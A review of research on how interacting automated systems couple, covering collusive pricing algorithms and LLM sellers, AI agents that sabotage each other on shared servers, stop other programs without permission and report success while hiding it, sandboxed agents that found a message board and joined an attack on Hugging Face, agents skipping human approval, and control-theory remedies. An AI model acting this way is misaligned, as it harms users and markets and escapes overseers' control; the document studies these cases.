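Many economists use the word "collusion" only for high prices sustained by such rewards and punishments. Calvano and colleagues tested whether these programs met that definition by removing the conditions for punishment. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish a price cut, and they earned little more than competitive profits. The profit gain also fell to 16% when the discount factor δ was 0.35, because future punishment then mattered much less.

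### Price experiments that fall into step

Programs can also reach high prices without observing a rival at all. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers, each using a program built for a market with only one seller. Each program tests prices to find the most profitable one and treats any effect of the rival's price on its profit as random noise.

In its basic form, the program gives each price a score,

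average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current period and n is how often it has charged that price. It then charges the price with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for prices it has seldom tried.

Hansen and colleagues prove that if demand has no randomness and there are only two possible prices, two of these programs charge the same price in every period from the third onward. Each program tries both prices in the first two periods, and the two finish with identical records whether they try the prices in the same order or in opposite orders. Because they also follow identical rules, they then keep making the same choices. From then on, each program records the results of a high price only when its rival also charges it. The programs earn more when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one, so the share of periods with low prices shrinks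 towards zero.

The formula for demand in their simulations shows why this misleads the sellers. A seller that charges p while its rival charges q sells

0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q

units, which cost nothing to produce. If the rival stays at 0.40, the seller's sales are 0.72 − 0.9p, and its best price is also 0.40, the competitive level. But if q always equals p, sales appear to be 0.48 − 0.3p. The best price then seems to be 0.80, which is exactly what a monopolist would charge. Because the prices move together, customers seem only a third as sensitive to the seller's price as they really are.

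When both sellers charge 0.80, either could earn a third more by cutting its price to about 0.53 while the other's price stayed the same. The programs do not learn this because they rarely try a lower price while the other program's price is unchanged. Calvano's programs kept prices high because a cut led to punishment, whereas here the other seller would not punish the first cut.

The effect depends on how much random error obscures an experiment's result. The signal-to-noise ratio below compares the largest possible signal with the largest random error. Each row summarises the end of 500 simulations of two million periods each.

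| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Simulations with prices within one cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% |

When demand is noisy enough, the programs try different prices at different times, and the price stays near the competitive level. The effect also disappears if the programs experiment at random. Programs that picked a random price 1% of the time, and otherwise the price with the best average profit, ended at 0.41 or 0.42 regardless of the noise level.

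Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of the effect in Amazon prices for 830 products. The top two sellers' prices were more closely correlated, and higher relative to other sellers' prices, where the flow of new reviews suggested that demand was steadiest. This pattern fits the theory, but the researchers could not see the sellers' programs, costs or sales, and they do not claim that the mechanism caused it.

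### Spontaneous coupling

Random experiments don't always restore competition. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied Q-learning programs that explore randomly and independently, and that can't punish a rival because they have no memory of past prices. The programs' estimates can still become linked, which the researchers call spontaneous coupling.

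In one example, two firms with no costs each charge either 0.50 or 2. The cheaper firm serves the whole market, and if their prices are equal, the firms split it. The table shows one firm's profit.

| Its own price | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

The low price always earns more, so a firm that understood the market would charge it. The programs can instead go through a cycle:

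1. Both charge 2 and earn 1. Occasionally one tries 0.50 and earns 1.25, and eventually its estimate for the low price overtakes its estimate for the high one.
2. It switches to 0.50. Its rival now earns nothing and soon switches too.
3. Both earn 0.625, so their estimates for the low price fall.
4. While the price is low, they rarely try 2, so they barely update their estimates for it. Those estimates still largely reflect the time when both charged 2, and both programs return to it.

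Each program is using an outdated estimate, not retaliating. The two estimates go out of date together because the programs switch at nearly the same time.

More exploration would correct the estimates, but it can take a great deal. Banchio and Mantegazza calculated how much for a similar game. Two players each have two dollars and either keep them or put them into a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then shared equally. Keeping the money always pays more, whatever the other player does. If the programs start with identical estimates, coupling is impossible once the share of random choices reaches

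1 − √((2 − g)/g).

For g = 1.8 this is about 67%, far above the usual 10% or less in research on such programs. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. The researchers show in simulations, but do not prove, that the programs can still become coupled if they start with different estimates.

Coupling also disappears if a program learns about all its actions at the same rate. It can do this by working out, after each period, what the other price would have earned. In step 3 of the cycle, such a program would find that a price of 2 would have earned nothing, and would lower its estimate for that price too. The programs would then stay at 0.50.

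These results are hard to reconcile with those of Hansen and colleagues, whose programs experimented at random only 1% of the time and still priced competitively. This may be because their programs weight all past results equally, while Q-learning gives more weight to recent ones. The studies also differed in the number of possible prices. Knowing that programs explore at random is therefore not enough to predict competitive prices without also knowing how they learn from the results.

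### Petrol stations in Germany

Germany requires petrol stations to publish their prices, so rivals' software can follow every change. Commercial pricing software advertised as using machine learning became widely available there in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the price records to study what happened to the stations' profit margins.

They first had to work out which stations used the software, since firms rarely disclose this. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two of the study's authors, describe the method. The researchers looked for sudden changes in four features of each station's pricing:

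- how many times a day it changed its price;
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes;
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how it responded to local weather.

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of the four measures had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

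A station might adopt the software for reasons that also affect its margin, so comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore estimated the effect using only the part of adoption they could predict from how many of the brand's stations had adopted. They reasoned that headquarters may subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station.

Clark and Ershov report that adopting the pricing software raised margins by about 15%. In the published study, margins rose only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software, and by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. If the software had only predicted demand better, it would probably have raised margins at stations without competitors too.

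The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier version of the study, the estimated increase was 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms.

In markets where every station had adopted a pricing algorithm, stations became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishments in Calvano's experiment. However, one of the four signs used to identify adoption was a faster response to competitors, so the method partly selects for this behaviour. The unchanged response to price rises is more informative, because a general increase in speed would have affected responses to both cuts and rises.

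The study cannot show whether separate programs learned from one another or whether the stations shared a supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If rivals used the same product, higher margins could come from its common design, pooled data or emergent coupling. *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition* (Harrington, 2020) showed that, in theory, a shared supplier can weaken competition even if only one firm in a market buys its software. The petrol study found no such effect in small markets where only some stations adopted pricing software.

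Pricing software can also lower prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of online sellers, finds that firms cut their prices by about 17% when they began using automatic repricing tools, and that market prices fell by nearly 10%. The study also reports that the tools' suppliers responded by adding effective "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to encourage competitors to follow. Because people designed these strategies to escape the price war, they are weaker evidence for coupling that nobody intended.

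### Slow learning and artificial markets

The most practical objection to the simulations is that the programs learn too slowly to matter. In a typical setting, Calvano's programs needed 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. They tested the second reply by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the programs had learned applied only to their old partners. The profit gain then recovered most of this loss in less than a tenth of the original time. Training in advance therefore shortens the process but does not let programs collude from the first day.

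Another objection is that the markets are artificial. Calvano's team tested many complications and found substantial gains in all of them, but introduced each one separately. The team did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs, which would make it hard for a rival to tell a price cut that reflects lower costs from one that breaks the pattern. It also did not settle whether very different kinds of programs would coordinate as easily. Most such research lets sellers choose only a price. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) sets out to remove this limitation by letting them choose advertising as well.

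The petrol study avoids these problems because it uses real prices, but it has to infer which stations used the software. A station could have changed its pricing because of a new manager or a new competitor. The researchers required two changes within four weeks, which makes such coincidences less likely, and the clustering in summer 2017 supports their interpretation. Neither proves that any given station had adopted the software. The study found higher margins in a real market but doesn't show the mechanism. Simulations can show the mechanism, but they can't establish how common it is.

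### Language models as sellers

Language models weaken the objection about speed because they begin with general knowledge about prices and competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 into a market modelled on Calvano's. The agents saw past prices and their own profits, and wrote notes for their later decisions. Within 300 rounds, or about ten months at one price change a day, they were charging more than the competitive price, although their instructions did not mention collusion.

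Small differences in the instructions changed how high the prices went. In their written reasoning, the agents often mentioned wanting to avoid a price war, which suggests behaviour closer to Calvano's punishments than to spontaneous coupling. Both sellers also ran on the same model, so some of the effect may be correlated behaviour, with both copies reaching the same conclusion about how to price.

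Other experiments let the agents communicate, and the result is ordinary collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports that simulated sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs described a simulated vending-machine business in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed fixed prices to its competitors, who agreed. An investigator could find that agreement in the messages, but programs that respond only to prices leave no such record.

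### Laws on shared software and agreements

Competition law mostly forbids agreements to keep prices high, not high prices themselves. As Clark and Ershov explained in 2023, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most countries, even if the software learned not to compete with a rival's.

California's Assembly Bill 325, one of two American state laws passed in 2025 that directly address pricing software, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to begin, because a complaint no longer has to rule out the possibility that the firms acted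 independently. To win, the plaintiff must still prove an agreement or coercion.

Applying that definition to the cases above shows how little emergent coupling it covers.

| Case | Position under California's new provisions |
|---|---|
| Two booksellers with their own pricing rules | Outside, because they share no algorithm |
| Hansen's sellers, even with the same program | Outside, because the program uses no competitor data |
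| Q-learning programs from one supplier that track each other's prices | Unlawful only with an agreement or coercion |

New York's law on rents, in force since December 2025, goes further in one respect because it can apply to landlords who never dealt with one another. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that gathers data from two or more landlords. But it covers only rented housing, and it targets software that combines landlords' data.

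Neither law was written for separate programs that come to affect one another only through prices. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that pricing algorithms can raise prices above the competitive level without collusion, and proposes regulating when and how firms set prices. For instance, a limit on how often firms may change their prices would apply whether or not they had an agreement.

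Both Calvano's team and Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets. An authority could cut a simulated rival's price and check whether the program retaliates. This would identify programs like those Calvano's team studied, but it could miss those studied by Hansen's team and by Banchio and Mantegazza, which do not retaliate and become coupled only while another program is also learning. To find that kind of coupling, an authority would have to obtain competing firms' programs and run them together.

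## AI agents with conflicting tasks on shared computers

AI agents that control computers can edit files, stop programs and lock other users out, so a conflict between them can grow in many more ways than one between pricing programs, which can respond to a rival only by changing a price. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how agents behaved when the company made them share a server, a job queue and a market.

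### Three agents and one program

In the main experiment, Anthropic told three copies of one model to migrate the same program from Python, each to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The program ran on a fourth machine that all three could reach. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for four hours.

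No result could satisfy all three instructions. Each agent's first moves were still locally rational, since an agent that finds its finished work missing has good reason to put it back. The conflict then grew in a loop, which in simplified form runs as follows:

1. One agent puts its version of the program into service and displaces another agent's version.
2. The second agent treats this as sabotage, restores its own version and sets up a script to keep it there.
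3. The script undoes the first agent's next attempt, which now looks like sabotage too.
4. The first agent disables the script or the account behind it, and the second agent responds in kind.

Every model that Anthropic tested soon treated the interference as deliberate. The agents took one another's defences as new attacks, which created a positive feedback loop. They blocked one another's accounts, repeatedly stopped one another's programs and disguised their own code. Some defences were scripts that ran over and over, so the conflict continued without further decisions by the agents that wrote them.

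Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended.

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent took away the others' access |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to stand down or on some other solution |
| Not settled | The agents were still in conflict after four hours |

With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

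In runs that reached a truce, the agents recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions rather than attacking them. Many then left written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. This broke the loop at its second step. The routers in BAD GADGET cannot break their loop this way, because they can exchange routes but not their reasons for preferring them.

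Agents sometimes agree to a truce that their users would not want. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest for the fastest version. In one run, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions. If the agents had worked for different organisations, such a contest would have needed rules that every owner accepted.

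### A flooded queue, a branch name and matching prices

Anthropic's other experiments involved no sabotage. In one, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. During one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,500 requests.

The queue shows both coupling and correlated behaviour. The agents arrived at the same tactic, which fits Anthropic's view that agents with similar models and contexts act alike. Each agent's requests also used bandwidth that the others needed. The result looks like retry storms in cloud systems, where repeated requests crowd out useful work. However, Anthropic does not report whether the agents sent requests faster as the queue filled up, so the flood could have come from many agents making the same bad choice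 at the start, with no feedback loop.

Agents' behaviour can also be correlated without any coupling between them. In an early version of a game-building project, 30 agents based on the same model started work at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, with the same name. Changing one agent's choice would probably not have changed the others', since they had no earlier choices to react to. But the shared name could cause coupling afterwards, because agents that write to the same branch can disrupt one another's work.

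The pricing game is harder to classify. Three to eight agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost them all the same. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which is ordinary collusion. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

The board coupled the agents, much as published prices did in the earlier pricing experiments. Copies of one model would also tend to pick similar prices. Matching prices are weak evidence of what Anthropic calls collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also match prices under ordinary competition. Anthropic also does not report how far prices stayed above cost in the games without a private channel.

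Agents can also avoid coupling by working separately. In a later version of the game project, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours. As the groups grew, the share of code changes that made it into the finished game fell, most steeply with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files, which prevented conflicts but gave up much of the benefit of working together. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still merged most of its changes.

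### A conflict that the researchers built

The migration experiment is good evidence of what these agents do once they are in conflict, but it provides little evidence of how often conflicts arise, because Anthropic made the tasks incompatible on purpose. The company says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the design, but it does not describe the incident.

The agents also ran on the same model, so the experiment cannot fully separate coupling from correlated behaviour. Coupling certainly occurred, since each agent's actions changed what the others found on the server. But all three may have suspected sabotage because they had the same training. Testing this would require runs with mixed models, which might de-escalate the conflict or misinterpret one another's actions even more.

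Permissions also mattered. In one run, Mythos Preview noted in its reasoning that it had full administrative control and could remove the others' access, but that this might harm "real colleagues". With ordinary accounts, the agents would still have disagreed about the program, but none could have locked the others out, so fewer runs could have ended by force.

The 98% figure for Mythos 5 suggests that newer models handle such conflicts much better, but Anthropic counts as truces some runs in which a Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. An hour without access to a company's live server could do real damage even if the agent responsible later apologised. Anthropic also warns that more capable models can take forceful action sooner, so being better at a task does not in itself make a model better at coordinating.

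### Two weeks with real tools

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave up most of this experimental control for realism. They ran six agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. The agents had email accounts, chat servers, their own files and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty researchers then tried to make the agents fail.

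The eleven case studies include runaway use of resources and unsafe practices that passed from one agent to another. In one case, an agent disabled its own email program after somebody other than its owner pressed it to delete a message. An agent told to check email and reply when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly, because nobody had told it when to stop. Two agents with that instruction could have kept replying to each other indefinitely, like the two copies of Call ASAP in the telephone network.

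The agents showed less initiative than Anthropic's. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions and rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work alone. This may be because Anthropic's agents had a definite goal and an obstacle to reaching it.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. They ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting several people use one agent. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, but each chat server hosted only one model, so the study provides little evidence about groups of agents running on different models.

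*Mind Viruses* (2026) examined more directly how bad behaviour spreads, using self-propagating ideas among agents in a shared workspace. Agents often schemed against others, even in pairs where neither agent had started with the idea.

### Agents from different developers

No published study appears to have put agents from different developers into Anthropic's three-way conflict. The closest is *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models from six families, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. In each of its 268 cases, a program already doing useful work held something the agent needed, such as a lock, a network port or disk space. The agent could stop that program, but nobody had told it that it was allowed to.

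In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and left the other program broken. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, so the tendency is not limited to one developer. By type of case, the rate was lowest, at 13.9%, when sharing the resource would only have slowed the work down.

The agents were more likely to interfere deliberately when they recognised the conflict with the other program, doing so in 68.5% of those runs compared with 36.1% of the rest. Adding an instruction to avoid affecting existing work lowered the share of successful takeovers only to 38.2%. In nearly a third of the takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent reported success without mentioning the conflict or what it had done about it.

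These figures come from a stress test in which the existing program never took countermeasures, so they cover the first step of the loop in Anthropic's experiment but not the escalation.

Locks would prevent many of these conflicts if agents used them properly. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on tasks in which scripted agents made contradictory reports or competed for files and permissions. The best model passed 28.7% of the tasks. Even leading models failed more than 58% of the closing steps, often because they didn't release a lock or hand over the work. An unreleased lock blocks the next agent, which may then break the lock.

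*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested teams that combined models from different developers, namely GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each team shared a code repository and a message board, and had to fix a bug and pass a test that no correct fix could pass. The rules forbade changing the test. The agents usually checked one another's claims before acting on them. In separate runs with one agent at a time, none changed the test after reading that another agent had done so. The study was small and the teammates shared a goal, so it does not replicate the conflict Anthropic studied, but it counts against the idea that agents readily copy any misconduct they hear about.

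By contrast, agents cooperated in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep programs apart. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks found one another through an internal store of software packages, and one of them opened a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

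Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first step with 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, no agent posted, although the board was still running. One line in a file was thus enough to connect agents that nobody had meant to connect. In another version, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule against messaging other workers. The rebuilt incident went no further because no agent with a key opened the board.

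### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Developers mostly test agents one at a time. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) argues that the results often don't hold for groups. A group may lack a property that every member has, such as accepting human correction, or have a property that no member has, such as a dangerous ability.

In the simplest case, agents become unsafe by combining their abilities. Suppose one agent can read confidential records but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can send messages outside but cannot read the records. Together they can leak a record, though neither could alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of this and describes its counterexample as intentionally minimal. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar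 conclusion and cite older work by McCullough, who showed that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one. These proofs show that testing agents separately cannot, in general, guarantee that they are safe together, but not that groups of safe agents are usually unsafe.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies human control using a model in which an agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure whether its action would help often does best to wait, because the human will probably block the action if it is harmful.

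Their example is a company with two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is

0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are what each campaign would earn alone. A manager knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly. The table shows the result that agent 1 expects from each of its options.

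| What agent 2 does | Agent 1 launches | Agent 1 waits | Agent 1 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.48 |
| Waits | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Cancels | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0 |

If agent 2 cancels its campaign, agent 1 does best to wait for the manager. If it doesn't, waiting lets the manager run campaign 2 alone, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 therefore launches without approval. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Either agent would have deferred to the manager if the other had been absent.

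The margins are narrow because the example is close to a threshold. With this much uncertainty, a lone agent stops waiting once it expects a gain above 0.5. Agents in groups still defer if the campaigns' results add up, because campaign 2 then contributes the same amount whatever agent 1 does. Agrawal and colleagues found that deference can fail under many other rules for combining results, but their analysis covers two agents that choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Communication might help, as it did when Anthropic's agents reached a truce.

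The strongest experimental evidence comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. Ten tasks asked for business advice in situations where American regulators had taken action against real companies, and two were software projects. In every task, a commercial goal conflicted with ethical limits. On average, the teams served the commercial goal better but followed the model developer's guidelines less closely.

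On a seven-point ethics scale, single copies of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents refused more often, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed all refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found a gap.

The transcripts suggest that agents with a narrow part of the job lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole job. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, so a refusal that would have ended a single agent's work had little effect on the team.

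Shen and colleagues tested five models from two developers and claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist. The agents worked in teams with assigned roles and a common goal, so the links between them were designed. The experiment supports the argument that the safety of individual agents does not carry over to groups, but it is not a case of emergent coupling.

The OpenAI incident is closer to emergent coupling, because the agents found a link nobody had intended. Anderson cites it as a sign that groups can make misconduct worse, but also notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. On that reading, the group strengthened a fault its members already had, which is a weaker claim than saying that safe agents formed an unsafe group.

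## Methods for detecting and limiting interactions

Control engineers dealt with control loops that disturb one another long before AI agents existed, and they have methods for predicting, detecting and limiting the effects. The methods differ mainly in what they require users to know. Some require measurements of every loop, others need only a guarantee about each system or a record of its past behaviour, and the simplest require almost no knowledge of the other systems. These requirements matter most when the systems belong to separate owners who keep their designs secret.

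### Measuring how loops affect each other

The relative gain array compares how strongly a control loop affects its target when the other loops are off and when they are on. *Multivariable Feedback Control*, a textbook by Skogestad and Postlethwaite, credits it to Bristol, who published it in 1966.

Suppose two heaters warm the north and south halves of an open-plan office, and each has its own thermostat. One unit of heat raises the temperature by 1 degree in the heater's own half and by 0.8 degrees in the other half. With the south thermostat off, turning the north heater up by one unit warms the north half by 1 degree. With the south thermostat on and controlling its half perfectly, three things happen:

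1. The extra heat from the north heater would warm the south half by 0.8 degrees.
2. The south thermostat prevents this by turning its own heater down by 0.8 units.
3. This cools the north half by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 degrees.

The north half therefore warms by only 0.36 degrees. The relative gain is the effect with the other loop off divided by the effect with it on, here 1/0.36, or about 2.8. For two loops with direct gains g₁₁ and g₂₂ and cross gains g₁₂ and g₂₁, the formula is

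λ = 1 / (1 − g₁₂g₂₁ / (g₁₁g₂₂)).

An engineer who noticed the weak effect might make the north thermostat 2.8 times as strong. This would work only while the south thermostat was also on. If the strengthened thermostat removes the whole error in one step when both are on, it multiplies the error by 1 − 2.8 = −1.8 at each step when it runs alone, so the temperature swings further each time.

| Relative gain | What the other loops do to this one |
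|---|---|
| 1 | Leave its effect unchanged |
| Between 0 and 1 | Strengthen its effect |
| Above 1 | Weaken its effect |
| Below 0 | Reverse its effect |

A reversal is the most dangerous case, because the controller then makes its own error worse. *Interaction*, a chapter of a control textbook, gives an example with direct gains of 1 and cross gains of 2 and 1, which make the relative gain −1. If k is the gain of the second controller, the first loop's steady effect is (1 − k)/(1 + k), which falls to zero at k = 1 and is negative above that. Swapping the controllers' inputs fixes this by keeping the effect positive for every k.

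Engineers who run both loops can also cancel the interaction with a decoupler, which mixes the two controllers' signals. To warm only the north half of the office by 1 degree, the decoupler would turn the north heater up by 2.8 units and the south heater down by 2.2. The coordination matrix for mobile networks uses the same idea. Skogestad and Postlethwaite advise against decouplers when relative gains are large, typically 5 to 10 or more, because small errors in the inputs then have large effects.

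A relative gain of 1 does not prove that systems are independent. The relative gain is still 1 when one loop disturbs another but is not disturbed in return, so the method misses one-way dependencies, which can carry a cascade. The value can also depend on how fast the signals change. In the textbook's model of a pressurised vessel, it is 1 for very slow and very fast changes but about 0.25 in between.

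Measuring these gains requires changing each input while holding the others constant. A single operator can do this easily. *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026), for example, uses the array on a simulated cement plant to choose which setting should control which measurement. A cloud customer and its provider could take the same measurements without sharing code, but they would have to agree to pause their controllers in turn.

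### Limits on each system's gain

The small-gain theorem can guarantee the stability of two systems connected in a loop without a full set of measurements. The loop is stable if each system is stable on its own and the product of their gains is below one. A system's gain is the largest possible ratio of the size of its output signal to the size of its input signal.

The reason is that a disturbance shrinks on every trip around the loop. If it starts at size d, it is at most γ₁γ₂d after one trip and (γ₁γ₂)²d after two, so all the trips together add up to at most

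d / (1 − γ₁γ₂).

With gains of 0.5 and 1.6, the product is 0.8 and the total is at most five times the original disturbance.

The small-gain theorem ignores timing, so some stable loops fail its test. But an engineer who knows only a limit on the other system's gain cannot do much better, because a system that violates the small-gain condition cannot be guaranteed stable with every partner within that limit. Khong and van der Schaft (2017) proved this for certain time-varying systems in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, extending an older result.

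An owner can measure and limit its own system's gain without seeing anyone else's design. However, only the product of the systems' gains matters, so the owners need to agree beforehand how much gain each may use. For example, if one program's gain is the number of servers it adds per thousand requests, and its partner's is the number of requests it sends per server, no one can judge whether either figure is high or low without multiplying the two.

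The allowance also depends on how many systems there are. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) builds a limit for a large system from limits on its parts, checking the small-gain condition at every feedback loop. Gains multiply when systems act one after another and can add up when they act side by side, so an allowance that is safe for two systems may be unsafe for ten.

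### Energy at the connection

Passivity offers a guarantee that needs no shared allowance. A passive system never gives out more energy through its connection than it has taken in. Springs and electrical resistors are passive, but batteries are not. If u is the signal coming in and y the response, a system is passive when

∫₀ᵀ u(t)y(t) dt ≥ 0 for every time T.

At an electrical connection, u could be the voltage and y the current, so their product is power. Two passive systems in a negative feedback loop cannot keep adding energy to a disturbance, and the loop is stable if one of them also loses energy whenever it is active. This holds however high their gains are.

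Each owner can test passivity at its own connection point, and needs to know only that whatever is on the other side is passive too. Khong and van der Schaft give the example of a robot touching surroundings that its designer knows only to be passive. For the class of systems they study, they prove that the only way to guarantee stability is to make the robot passive as well, with some loss of energy.

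Delay can easily destroy passivity. Suppose a signal alternates between +1 and −1. If a controller responds immediately and in proportion, its response always has the same sign as the signal, so the product of the two is positive. If it responds one step late, its response always has the opposite sign, and the sum of the products becomes negative. Passivity is therefore hard to achieve for programs that act on old measurements, such as Ford's load balancer.

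It suits electricity grids better, but the transmission lines connecting the systems are not passive in the sense the theorem requires. Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids*, compensate for this by limiting how strongly each inverter changes its voltage in response to reactive power. The table applies their condition to two identical inverters joined by one line, with equal voltages at both ends. The gains are in units scaled to the strength of the line.

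| Power on the line, as a share of its maximum | Highest gain that passes |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No limit |
| 50% | 3.2 |
| 71% | 1.2 |
| 87% | 0.5 |

Inverters with a gain of 2 meet the stability condition when the line is half loaded but fail it at 71% load, even if their settings have not changed. Failing does not prove that they will oscillate, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Owners can check the condition line by line, but they need to know how heavily each line is loaded. An owner connected to several lines also has to divide its safety margin among them, in agreement with the neighbour at the other end of each line.

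### Promises between systems

Some systems, such as a refund program, have no obvious gain or energy to measure. An assume-guarantee contract can cover them by pairing an assumption about a system's surroundings with a guarantee about its own behaviour. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares such contracts to the datasheets of components, since engineers can use one without knowing how the component works inside. Contracts for Ford's two controllers might look like this:

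| System | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancer | Server speeds change by at most 5% a minute | It moves at most 10% of the traffic a minute |
| Power optimiser | Traffic changes by at most 10% a minute | It changes server speeds by at most 5% a minute |

Once the companies have agreed on the contracts, each can check its own guarantee without seeing the other's code. Someone must still show that the guarantees together produce the intended result. These two guarantees would slow any swings in traffic but would not rule them out. By contrast, there is a proof that internet routes settle when networks follow the Gao-Rexford conditions.

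If two contracts depend on each other and both controllers exceed their limits at the same moment, each company can say that the other broke its assumption. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns that such circular reasoning can lead to intuitive but invalid conclusions. One solution is to show that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each system keeps its guarantee at the next step if both have held so far.

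*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) applies this reasoning to groups of learning agents. In its simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. The outcome is unsafe only if both choose 1, and the team's reward is highest when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. Without a contract, each agent has to be safe whatever the other does, so both must choose 0. If agent 2 guarantees to always choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

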